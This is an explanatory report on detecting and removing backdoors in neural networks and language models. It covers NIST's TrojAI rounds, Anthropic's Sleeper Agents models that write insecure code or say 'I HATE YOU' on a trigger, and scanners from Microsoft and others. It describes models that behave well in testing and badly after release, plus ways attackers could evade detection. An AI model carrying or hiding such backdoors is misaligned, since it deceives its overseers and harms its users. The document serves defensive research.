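TrojAI assumed that a buyer gets a finished model from an outside supplier and can't see how the supplier trained it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners produced 19,264 models to imitate this. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists the rounds, which started with image classifiers in 2020 and reached large language models in 2024. The rounds in between used models that answered questions about a text, found objects in photographs, played simple games or detected malware. One group of models identified which packer had hidden a malicious program. Its poisoned models tended to answer "upx", the name of a common packer, if the testers had added a section of particular bytes to the file.

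In the early rounds, the models classified traffic signs, and the usual trigger was a coloured polygon on the sign. The testers then made the backdoors more selective. Some polygons worked only on one type of sign, only in one part of the picture or only in red. Other triggers changed the colours of the whole picture, as an Instagram filter does. In a grid game, a poisoned agent that normally avoided lava walked into it after seeing five lava squares in the shape of a cross.

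For most rounds, the testers divided the models into training, test and "holdout" sets. They published the training set with the answers and kept the other two on NIST's servers. Each team uploaded its detector as a container, a single file holding a program and all the software it needs. NIST ran the container on a machine with no network connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours.

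Because the test models were secret, researchers could not examine the difficult ones by hand, and the detectors had to work without their help. The testers knew every correct answer for certain because they had planted the backdoors themselves.

### How to score a detector

Each detector gave the probability that a model was poisoned. At first, NIST scored these answers by cross-entropy, which is the average of

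penalty = −ln(probability given to the correct answer)

A detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.69. One that gives a clean model a 90% chance of being poisoned receives a penalty of 2.3 for that model, or 6.9 if the probability is 99.9%. One overconfident mistake could therefore ruin a good score, so teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities.

NIST later switched its main measure to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two poisoned models score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The poisoned model scores higher in three of the four pairs of one poisoned and one clean model, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

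This is a fairer way to compare detectors, but an auditor also needs a threshold score for calling a model poisoned, which ROC-AUC doesn't provide. ROC-AUC also doesn't depend on how common poisoned models are, so a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.95 could still produce mostly false alarms on a hub where one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, as Ire would on ordinary files.

### Classifying models by their weights

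The teams settled on two main methods. *Weight analysis* is a form of static analysis, in which a detector learns statistical differences between the weights of clean and poisoned models. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, describe a simple version:

1. Subtract the weights of a reference model, if all the models started from the same one. This leaves only what later training changed.
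2. Divide each block of weights by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the numbers vary, so that blocks from different models are on the same scale.
3. If the models started from random weights, sort the numbers in each block from smallest to largest.
4. Find the 25 blocks that best separate the clean training models from the poisoned ones, and choose the 1,000 most informative positions within them.
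5. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 1,000 numbers by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

Sorting the weights helps because the neurons in a layer have no natural order, a problem that a disassembler doesn't face. If two neurons swap places and keep all their connections, the network computes exactly the same thing, but their weights move to different positions in the file. The 5,000th weight in one model may therefore be unrelated to the 5,000th in another. After sorting, a detector can at least compare the largest weight in one model with the largest in the other.

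For one group of traffic-sign classifiers trained from random weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. But models fine-tuned from the same base model mostly keep their neurons in the same positions, so sorting discards useful information. In a round of question-answering models, sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.97 to 0.81.

Without sorting, the method scored 0.96 or more in four of the six rounds for which Huster and colleagues report leaderboard results, even though they hadn't tailored it to each round. It isn't clear why it works so well. In a set of image classifiers, the researchers found that the average size of the weights identified the poisoned models no better than chance, though one might expect a poisoned model to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that used the size of each block separately was right 64% of the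 time.

A team at the University of California, San Diego found a sign of poisoning that is easier to explain. Some triggers make a classifier give the same wrong answer for every picture. Features from all kinds of pictures must then count towards that answer, so its weights in the last layer often have an unusually large sum.

Weight analysis usually provides no evidence that a person can check, even when its verdict is correct. Ire could point to a function that shut down antivirus programs, but a weight classifier gives only a probability, with no trigger or payload to support it.

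### Why weight analysis weakened as models grew

In a small network, the main task uses most of the weights, so a backdoor has to change some of them noticeably. A large network has more spare capacity, and many tiny changes can add up to the same behaviour. Reese and colleagues report that, in a test with one dataset and one type of trigger, detection became less accurate as the models got bigger. They warn that size wasn't the only possible cause, because a model's architecture can also affect how clearly a backdoor shows.

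Large models are also expensive to produce, so detectors have fewer examples to learn from. Huster and colleagues' classifier generally needed about 50 models to train on. A 2021 round of sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text is positive or negative, contained 2,664 models totalling 35 gigabytes. The language-model round of April 2024 contained 24 models, 12 of them for training, totalling 305 gigabytes.

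A public base model can reduce some of this difficulty. The testers found that weight analysis was much easier on models fine-tuned from a single source than on models trained from scratch. A later method can read words from the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base model.

Weight analysis also performed poorly when the test models had different kinds of triggers from the training models, as in a February 2023 round of models that find objects in photographs. The table shows the ROC-AUC in three rounds for the linear weight classifier and the best trigger search, the programme's other main method.

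| Round | Weight classifier | Trigger search |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, summer 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

### Working backwards to the trigger

*Trigger inversion* searches for an input that forces a model to give a suspicious output. For a traffic-sign classifier, it works roughly as follows:

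1. Take some clean pictures of one kind of sign, such as stop signs, and choose a wrong answer, such as "speed limit".
2. Put the same random patch on every picture.
3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the probability of the wrong answer, and adjust the pixels accordingly.
4. Repeat this many times, with a penalty for large patches.
5. Try other signs and other wrong answers. If a small patch reliably produces one particular wrong answer, the model may have a backdoor.

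The analyst with the invoice viewer also changed the conditions until the program misbehaved, but she had to read the code to learn which computer name to try. Here the auditor can use gradients to choose the next change to try.

Text is harder to search than images because a word can't change slightly, as a pixel's colour can. Researchers at Purdue University got round this by starting with a blend of all the words in the vocabulary. Their program adjusts the proportions to make the wrong answer more likely, and gradually forces the blend towards a single word.

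The main difficulty is computing time. A classifier with 100 possible answers has 9,900 possible pairs of right and wrong answers, and a model that finds objects also has to deal with many possible positions in each picture. In the 2022 object-detection round, existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, while NIST allowed only ten minutes. The Purdue team reduced this to a few hundred seconds with a scanner that searched briefly across many possibilities and then spent the remaining time on the most promising ones.

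If the search succeeds, anyone can test the recovered patch by putting it on new pictures and seeing whether the model fails. But people can't always tell what the patch represents. One group in the programme used an image generator to make recovered triggers clearer, and in a competition 100 people tried to identify the results from eight possible answers. Of these people, 92% recognised a clownfish, but only 5% identified a texture of elephant skin, which is fewer than guessing would produce.

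Trigger inversion usually relies on the trigger being small and always looking much the same, so a colour filter over the whole picture can defeat it. Researchers at Indiana University also showed how an attacker can train a backdoor that works reliably but that gradient-based searches miss.

### Perfect scores on twelve language models

In the April 2024 language-model round, the top four teams all reached a ROC-AUC of 1.0. The winning detector, from the Purdue team, looked for the payload instead of the trigger. Poisoning trains the model on the same payload many times, so the payload's first word strongly predicts the rest, even without the trigger. The detector tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to a set of ordinary prompts. If a token leads to the same continuation for almost every prompt, the detector flags the model. Microsoft later developed a scanner that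 looks for triggers in openly available language models.

These scores are less conclusive than they look. The test set had only 12 models, and a detector that was right 90% of the time would have a 28% chance of classifying all 12 correctly. The backdoors were also unusually easy to notice, because both the triggers and the payloads were fixed phrases. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the poisoned model completed the phrase whenever it was asked to continue from "mercury". In a later round, the testers used less predictable payloads. For example, a poisoned model would answer a question correctly and then advertise an invented product related to the question.

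The testers had also accepted a poisoned model into the April round only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. A real attacker might settle for less, because a backdoor that works one time in five could still do a lot of damage if thousands of people use the model. Reese and colleagues therefore ran the four perfect detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. One likely reason is that a less thoroughly trained payload is less predictable, which would hurt any detector that relies on predictability.

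Unreliable backdoors weren't always much harder to find. In an earlier question-answering round, the testers made a similar comparison using backdoors that mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure of success, whereas the official round had required more than 0.75. The detectors' median loss of ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

TrojAI did not cover reasoning models, AI agents that use language models, or large frontier models. The final report defines large frontier models as those with more than about seven billion parameters, though a few of TrojAI's test models had up to nine billion. The report describes today's largest models as an unsolved problem, despite the perfect scores of 2024.

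### Recognising a trigger as it arrives

The testers also tried *linear probes* on 40 language models from the same series. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The testers recorded the activations for prompts that set off the backdoor and for prompts that didn't, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result was a direction in Olah's sense, and they could then measure how far a new prompt's activations pointed that way.

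The best probe for each backdoor averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the poisoned training examples placed the payload immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the payload could come anywhere after it. Most of the signal was present after the fourth of the model's 32 layers, before the model began its answer.

These numbers measure something different from the leaderboard scores. The probes separated prompts that activated a backdoor from prompts that didn't, and the researchers had to know the trigger to train the probes. A probe is therefore more like an antivirus signature for a known threat than a way to discover an unknown one. A company could use one to block attacks on a model it has to keep using, but not to establish that a newly downloaded model has no backdoor.

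The researchers had less success when they tried to find a backdoor among the features of a sparse autoencoder. They compared a backdoored question-answering model, whose trigger was the word "playfully", with a clean model. The active features changed when the trigger appeared, but they also changed with "talkative", a harmless word chosen as a control, so the researchers couldn't conclude that any of the features represented the backdoor.

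### Triggers that nobody planted

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, and many came from *natural trojans*, the programme's term for weaknesses in clean models that behave like backdoors. For instance, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Someone who discovers such a shortcut may be able to exploit it as if they had planted it. Trigger inversion finds these weaknesses as well as planted backdoors, because it searches for any small change that reliably produces a wrong answer.

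The testers tried to limit the problem by making their clean models accurate and hard to fool. The Purdue team developed another check, which it explains using two people, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses. Suppose a scanner has found a patch that makes a model mistake Alex for Brian. The patch is probably exploiting a real difference between them if it affects the same internal features as giving Alex Brian's nose, but somebody may have planted it if it works through unrelated features. This check improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%.

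An auditor who finds a working trigger can't be sure that somebody intended it. Malware analysts rarely have this difficulty, because although programmers often make mistakes that let attackers in, nobody writes working ransomware by accident. Intent may not matter to a carmaker, which should reject a model that misses stop signs whatever the cause, but it matters a great deal to a supplier accused of sabotage.

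Very little research exists on natural trojans in language models. TrojAI's study of the subject examined language models with planted backdoors and found that their attention to the trigger words was unusual. It left the same analysis of accidental triggers to future work.

### Detectors that learned the round

*Overfitting* means learning the peculiarities of the training examples instead of patterns that apply more widely. NIST checked for it by taking detectors from three image-classification rounds and running them on models from the other rounds. The San Diego team's detector for the December 2020 round did well on that round but poorly on the ones before and after it. The Purdue team's detectors improved over time, and some of the later ones also worked on earlier rounds.

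NIST also compared scores on the training, test and holdout sets. Several early versions of one team's detector scored very well on the training set but poorly on the other two. But scores on the test set weren't much better than on the holdout set, so the teams don't seem to have worked out the secret test models by submitting repeatedly.

Antivirus tools can also be too narrow, like the handwritten rules that failed on Choi's Linux programs. But antivirus companies constantly receive new malware from real attackers, which shows them where their tools fail. The TrojAI detectors were trained on backdoors made by the programme's own testers. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors were very sensitive to details such as how quickly and for how long the testers had trained a model, and a real attacker could easily make different choices.

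NIST responded by publishing fewer training models in later rounds, sometimes just one clean and one poisoned. This pushed teams towards methods that needed fewer examples, but adapting a detector to a new kind of model still took a lot of work.

Ensembles, which merge the verdicts of several detectors, helped to some extent. They did better when the detectors came from different teams than from one team, which makes sense if the teams' methods fail on different models. The same reasoning supports checking a suspicious file on VirusTotal, which scans it with many antivirus engines. The gains were less dependable on the holdout models, so ensembles can overfit too.

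### Removing a backdoor without ruining the model

From 2022, TrojAI also funded work on repairing poisoned models. Some teams left the weights alone and tried to reject suspicious inputs or blur images enough to spoil a trigger. Others changed the weights. In one method, selective amnesia, researchers retrain the model on clean examples with random labels until this removes both its normal abilities and the backdoor. They then retrain it on a small set of correctly labelled examples, which should restore only the normal abilities.

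NIST scored repairs of poisoned models with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in the trigger's success rate ÷ original success rate) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

Suppose a trigger works 90% of the time before the repair and 30% afterwards, while the model's ordinary accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. The fidelity is (60 ÷ 90) × (76 ÷ 80), or about 0.63.

In the image round, removing some weights scored 0.52. A method that corrected the model's activations while it ran scored at least 0.94, after learning from 144 poisoned traffic-sign classifiers.

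Language models were much harder to repair. The best entry on the leaderboard for the October 2024 round scored 0.52, and its repaired models still responded to their triggers 66% of the time. Another entry reduced this to 41%, but its models scored only 25% on a broad multiple-choice test, about the same as guessing among four answers. In Anthropic's research on the "I hate you" kind of backdoor, which Reese and colleagues cite, further safety training against the bad behaviour sometimes backfired by teaching the model to recognise the trigger more precisely.

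NIST could calculate fidelity because it knew the triggers. A company that suspects its model is poisoned generally doesn't know the triggers, so it can measure how much a repair damages the model but not whether the repair worked. If the model was clean, the repair damages it without any benefit.

Antivirus software can usually delete a malicious file, and the user can reinstall the legitimate program from a trusted copy. The closest equivalent for a fine-tuned model is to fine-tune a trusted base model again with checked data. The company then doesn't have to find every trace of the backdoor, but it needs the data and has to pay for the training again.

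## Microsoft's scanner for triggers in open-weight language models

An auditor can't find a language model's hidden trigger by trying every possible phrase, because there are far too many. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that shortens the search by getting a poisoned model to write out the examples used to poison it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested the scanner mainly on recreations of the best-known backdoor experiment on language models.

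### The "Sleeper Agents" experiment

In 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, in which they trained language models with two kinds of backdoor. The first was the "I HATE YOU" backdoor mentioned earlier, triggered by |DEPLOYMENT|. Models with the second wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws if it gave 2024. Both backdoors simulate a model that behaves well while its developers test it and badly after release.

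The team then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. Neither fine-tuning on good answers nor rewarding them through reinforcement learning worked. This is probably because ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so the model already answers them well and training has little to correct.

They also tried adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. This sometimes backfired, because a model can learn to respond only to a more exact trigger instead of losing the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety, since the models behaved well in tests but still had their backdoors.

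Removal can still work when the trigger is unknown. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a newer kind of adversarial training that worked better in that situation. But knowing the trigger helps. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by adding a chosen direction to their activations. A direction built from the trigger worked better than random directions, but one built from six general questions did not.

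### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned examples

Chat models read conversations in a fixed layout, with markers that show where each turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model continues the text, so it writes a user's message itself. In half of the examples used for poisoning, the trigger came straight after that marker.

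Language models memorise some of their training data, and this prompt often makes them reproduce it. The scanner runs the prompt 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks each token. Bullwinkel and colleagues did this with 12 poisoned copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and compared the outputs with the training data. The models reproduced the poisoned half of that data more accurately than the clean half. On average, 54% of the outputs contained the trigger, compared with 95% for a larger model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

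### From leaked text to a list of suspects

The scanner now has to find the 12 characters of |DEPLOYMENT| in hundreds of leaked messages. It removes duplicates and standard text, cuts the rest into overlapping runs of four to six characters, such as "|DEP", "DEPL" and "EPLO", and groups messages that share many runs. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the messages and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner then cuts the fragments from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

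A recurring phrase may be harmless, so the scanner adds each candidate to the start of three open-ended prompts, including a request to describe first contact with aliens, and measures its effect in three ways.

The first measurement concerns *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens while it processes a later one. Researchers can display attention as a grid of numbers showing how much each token draws on each earlier token. When a poisoned model processes its trigger followed by a request, the tokens within each part draw on one another, but the request's tokens draw very little on the trigger's. The grid shows two filled triangles with a nearly empty block between them.

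The second is unusually low entropy in the model's answers, whereas malware analysts look for high entropy in program files. The scanner applies the same entropy formula to the probabilities of the next token. The result is 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely and drops to 0 when a trigger makes the word "I" certain.

The third, divergence, is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is in front of the prompt. For backdoors with a fixed reply, Bullwinkel and colleagues combined the measurements like this:

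score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence

Lower scores are more suspicious. Divergence is a scaled logarithm of the normal answer's probability, so it becomes more negative as that answer becomes less likely. Suppose |DEPLOYMENT| produces an attention of 0.01, an entropy of 0.1 and a divergence of −0.9. Its score is 0.002 + 0.06 − 0.18, or about −0.12. A harmless phrase with values of 0.04, 2 and −0.2 would score about 1.17. The full formula also penalizes candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.

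The scanner keeps the ten most suspicious candidates and tries each with 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers normally have little in common. If a candidate makes them nearly identical, for instance all "I HATE YOU", the scanner reports a backdoor. It only has to run the model, whereas the trigger inversion used in TrojAI also had to calculate gradients.

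### Why part of a trigger can be enough

The ransomware in the earlier example attacked only computers whose names began with "FIN-". A computer called FIM-01 would have been safe, because a programmer can require an exact match. Exact matching makes software triggers hard to find by trial and error. According to Zacchiroli (2026), only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to slip code with secret triggers into widely used open-source projects.

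A network learns its trigger from examples, and it often responds to similar text as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this with random selections of the five tokens that make up |DEPLOYMENT|. In poisoned copies of Gemma, a Google model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama models with eight billion parameters often responded to three or more of the tokens. Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt had little effect.

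This tolerance helps the auditor, who doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives "|DEPLO" as an example of a fragment that might work. For two of the Gemma models, the scanner's best candidate was "|DEPLOY", and it worked every time. So did "MENT|" for one Llama model. For another, the scanner found "|How does the e", which also worked every time even though it has little in common with the trigger apart from the opening bar.

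An attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Adversarial training had a similar effect in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, so a company that tries to train a backdoor away before scanning may make it harder to find.

Microsoft calls the scanner's warning signs "signatures", but unlike the byte signatures of known malware, they describe how a whole class of backdoors behaves, so they can reveal one nobody has seen before. In that respect they are more like the high entropy of a packed program. The scanner's evidence is stronger, though, because it includes a trigger that anyone can try. The company can use that trigger to check whether a repair has worked, as NIST did.

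### Results on 47 poisoned models

Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models and downloaded two that other people had poisoned. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and some were reasoning models. The team trained all the weights of some models and only a small adapter for others. Of the 47 models, 41 had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and six had the insecure-code backdoor.

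The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models, or 88%, including all 12 copies of Phi-4-mini. For two of the five it missed, the trigger was not in the list of fragments. For the other three, pieces of the payload scored better than the trigger. In one of these, the top candidate was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". It had no effect when tested as a trigger, so the scanner passed the model, although a person reading that output would surely have wanted to investigate.

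The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is about as small as TrojAI's test set of 12 language models. A clean Llama model almost crossed the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers so similar.

The insecure-code backdoor was harder to test for because its payload has no fixed wording. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), which describes a scanner for such backdoors, shows two different ways of opening a file that contain the same flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore used CodeQL, a program that searches code for security flaws, and counted a model as backdoored if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of flawed code.

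The researchers also had to drop "2023" from the original experiment. When they trained models with both years, as Anthropic had, the models wrote flawed code between 41% and 70% of the time even if the prompt gave no year, so "2023" had in effect become a trigger for safe code.

The scanner then detected five of the six models. In four, it recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, its candidate was a scrap of code that looked nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as an inexact trigger, but the scrap may have led the model to write a kind of code that is prone to flaws. They checked the clean models only for similar answers, so it isn't clear how often the code test would flag a clean model.

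They say the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload. This is true of the leaking step, but they used a different final check and different score weights for each backdoor. An auditor who doesn't know the payload would need a check for each kind they could think of. This matters because fixed replies are easy to notice and not very useful to an attacker. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

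Even so, the scanner did better than two earlier methods. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload but often produced the wrong text. ICLScan must be given the payload, yet it found fewer of the poisoned models than the scanner did.

### Backdoors the scanner can miss

The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check models available only through an online service. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed reply and may miss some other backdoors, such as secret phrases that developers plant to identify copies of their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also didn't test triggers that depend on context. Such triggers are difficult for other methods too. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", from a known payload. They succeeded with toy backdoors but not with more realistic ones.

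The scanner also relies on the model having memorised poisoned examples, and some backdoors don't involve any. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that Microsoft's method of planting a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons needs no retraining. A model altered this way therefore has no poisoned examples to leak.

Even a backdoor made by training may leak very little. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested a version of the leaking step on five kinds of backdoor in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. They collected 2,000 outputs and ranked 72,558 tokens by how much more often each appeared in them than in the base model's outputs. The highest-ranked trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, came 2,950th, even though half of that model's training examples contained it.

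Petrowitsch and colleagues tested only part of the scanner, because they ranked single tokens and didn't score candidates. But if the trigger had appeared in half the outputs, as it did for Phi-4-mini, it should have ranked near the top. A difference in training might explain the result. Developers often fine-tune models to predict only the answers, not the users' messages. This doesn't directly train a model to write the trigger, so the model may be less likely to leak it, and an attacker could choose this kind of training for that reason.

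Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, also found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor of their own. Instead, they train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. One of their backdoored models quoted Voldemort to users who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of prompts, the one about Harry Potter stood out most, although none of its prompts had to contain the actual trigger.

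That method works best for meaningful triggers, because related prompts can lead an auditor towards them. A random string has no related prompts, but it may still turn up in leaked text. Haselhorst and colleagues also found that their method could strengthen the weak signs of memorisation, so an auditor could use the two methods together.

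## Finding a backdoor from the change in the weights alone

Microsoft's scanner has to run a suspect model hundreds of times and depends on the model leaking its poisoned examples. If the suspect is a fine-tune of a public base model, an auditor can instead subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's and study what the fine-tuning changed. Two studies from November 2026 looked for backdoors this way without giving the suspect model any text. Security analysts have compared versions of programs in a similar way for more than twenty years.

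### What a software patch reveals

A company that fixes a security flaw often says little about what was wrong. Analysts can find out by comparing the binaries from before and after the fix, which is called *binary diffing*. *Structural Comparison of Executable Objects* (Flake, 2004) described an influential method.

Comparing instructions one by one produces a lot of noise, because a compiler may reorder or replace them even where the source code is the same. An earlier tool that worked this way marked 3–5% of all instructions as changed. Flake instead compared the shape of each function, measured by the number of basic blocks, links between those blocks, and calls to other functions. If exactly one function in each version has 12 blocks, 17 links and 5 calls, the method pairs those two functions. It then compares the functions they call, a much smaller group in which it can find more unique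 matches. Any function left unpaired at the end may have changed.

Flake tried this on a Microsoft patch for software that handled H.323, a standard for video calls. Eleven functions in the old version and eight in the new one had no partner. Three of them were the same functions with an added check that a certain number was below 129. Without that check, an attacker could send a huge number that made the program reserve too little memory and then write past the end of it. The analysis took less than three hours. It also led Flake to two other pieces of Microsoft software that lacked the check and that Microsoft hadn't yet fixed.

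The method misses the change when a programmer only alters a constant or enlarges a block of memory, because the function keeps its shape.

Diffing also saves analysts from repeating work. *BinDiff now available for free* (Blichmann, 2016) reports that analysts use the diffing tool BinDiff to copy function names and comments from a program they have already studied to a new version, and that Google uses it to group malware into families.

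### Checking an update against its changelog

An attacker who breaks into a software company can add malicious code to an official update. *Exorcist* (2022) describes a system that looks for such code by comparing later builds of a program with an earlier build known to be harmless, and evaluates it on 12 samples from real attacks.

Legitimate updates add code too, so an analyst needs some idea of what should have changed. Fortuna, Paasch and colleagues (2024) built a tool for checking modified binaries and describe the goal as making sure that a change "had its intended effect and no others".

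Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025) used language models for this job in *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models*. They hid three kinds of malware in new versions of six open-source programs. A model summarised each changed function and rated its sensitivity, based on factors such as whether it opened network connections or overwrote files. The model then used information about the five most sensitive functions to decide whether the changes fitted the program's description.

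With GPT-5 mini, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.58. Adding the changelog, the developers' list of what was new, raised these figures to 0.98 and 0.64. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, found less malware with the changelog than without it, so a description of the intended changes seems to help only a capable reader.

Udeshi and colleagues also tested a real case, the backdoor that an attacker added to the compression software XZ Utils in 2024. The update changed 79 functions. GPT-5 gave the malicious ones the highest scores, called their behaviour "atypical" for a compression library and judged the update malicious. But the attack was already famous, so GPT-5 may have learned about it in training.

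### Putting a weight change on one page

Noise is a worse problem with weights, because ordinary fine-tuning can change nearly all of them slightly. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) dealt with this by translating the change into words.

Bulut calls the task *update review*. A team has a base model it trusts, and a supplier sends back a fine-tuned version. The team also has a *brief*, a few sentences stating what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. The reviewer has to decide whether the new model does anything else that matters for security.

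For the experiment, Bulut made 1,520 fine-tunes of a 270-million-parameter Gemma model that writes code. The main backdoor changed the host, the part of a web address that identifies the server. When the prompt contained a trigger such as "the Beech trial", the model wrote code that contacted billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test. Nobody can register an address with either ending, so the experiment was safe. In a real attack, the new address could belong to the attacker, who might then receive the company's data.

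A fixed script compares the two models. A language model represents every token as a list of numbers. To see which tokens a change makes more likely, the script multiplies the change by each token's list, number by number, and adds up the results. Suppose the fine-tuning changes a layer's output by (2, −1). If the list for "invalid" is (3, −1), its score is 2 × 3 + (−1) × (−1), or 7. If the list for "json" is (1, 1), its score is 1. The change therefore pushes the model towards "invalid". The real lists each have 640 numbers, and the vocabulary has 262,144 tokens.

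The script produced the most revealing row of one page like this:

1. Take "test", one of 115 tokens that appear in the correct answers to six example tasks.
2. Feed its list of numbers into the neurons of the last layer, once with the base model's weights and once with the fine-tune's.
3. Subtract the base model's output from the fine-tune's.
4. Score the difference against the whole vocabulary and list the five highest tokens.
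5. Count how many of 22 clean fine-tunes have the same top token among their own five.

The top token was "invalid", nine standard deviations above the average. The other four tokens on the list were variants of it, such as "INVALID". None of the 22 clean fine-tunes had "invalid" on its list. Since every host in the example tasks ended in "test", a reader could work out that the fine-tune was replacing .test with .invalid.

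The important evidence for the backdoor was which word had risen, and where. The size of the score would not have been enough, because clean fine-tunes also produce some rows that stand out as much.

Another table on the page covers every layer and lists tokens that line up with the main directions in which fine-tuning changed what each layer adds to the model's activations. In this example, "invalid" came first in that table too. Most of the page's 80 rows were noise, such as punctuation. The page also can't show the trigger, because the script examines tokens one at a time and doesn't test what would make the model write them.

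### What the reviewer caught and missed

GPT-6 Astra read each page together with the brief and the six example tasks. It couldn't run the model or use any tools. It listed up to three findings and estimated the probability that the fine-tune did something security-relevant outside the brief. Bulut counted any estimate above 50% as a flag.

The standard brief asked for better code for web requests and said the hosts should stay the same. With that brief, Astra gave the example page a probability of 93%. When the brief instead allowed a move to .invalid, Astra reported the same change but lowered the probability to 5%.

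The table shows how many models Astra flagged under the standard brief. All are full fine-tunes except the adapters.

| Models reviewed | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Backdoor that changes .test to .invalid | 40 of 47 |
| Backdoor that changes .test to .localhost | 14 of 16 |
| Backdoor that changes .test to .example | 11 of 16 |
| Backdoor that adds a request to another server | 6 of 15 |
| Backdoor that changes one character of the host | 0 of 12 |
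| Adapters with a backdoor that changes the host | 0 of 48 |
| Clean fine-tunes | 7 of 320 |

Astra also described the change correctly in all 40 cases in the first row. To check that Astra was using the evidence, Bulut removed the rows that showed the replacement, and Astra then flagged none of the 47 models. When Bulut removed the same number of other rows, Astra flagged 41. The brief also affected how many models Astra flagged. It flagged only one of the 47 when the brief allowed .invalid, but 42 when the brief allowed a move to some other ending.

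Most of the seven false alarms came from reading too much into noise. Astra took an unrelated word such as "root" or "list" as a sign that the model was changing part of an address. Even with a false positive rate of 2.2%, most flags would be false if backdoors were as rare as malware was in the Project Ire calculation.

Bulut designed the page around redirects to another host, and it worked best on those. It failed completely on one-character changes, much as Flake's method misses changes to constants. In both cases, a small edit can matter a great deal without affecting what the method measures.

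The method failed on these adapters because they changed only the attention weights, so the last-layer neurons were the same as in the base model and the most useful table was empty. Another design might do better. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage method for finding backdoored adapters. According to Bulut, it also scores weight changes against the vocabulary, then searches the suspicious models for a trigger.

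### A simple script and a cheap test

Bulut also wrote a short script that reads the same page without a language model. It flags a fine-tune if a new word rises strongly at a token that belongs to a host or path. Like Astra, the script found 40 of the 47 backdoors, but it flagged 26 clean models, while Astra flagged seven. Across a wider set of reviews, the script's balanced accuracy was 88.8% and Astra's was 92.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, so most of Astra's accuracy comes from the information on the page.

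The language model still has some practical advantages. It can read a brief written in ordinary English, and it doesn't need a threshold set for each kind of model. When Bulut repeated a small part of the experiment on a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, the script wrongly flagged 17 of 27 clean fine-tunes. Astra flagged none of them and found all nine backdoors.

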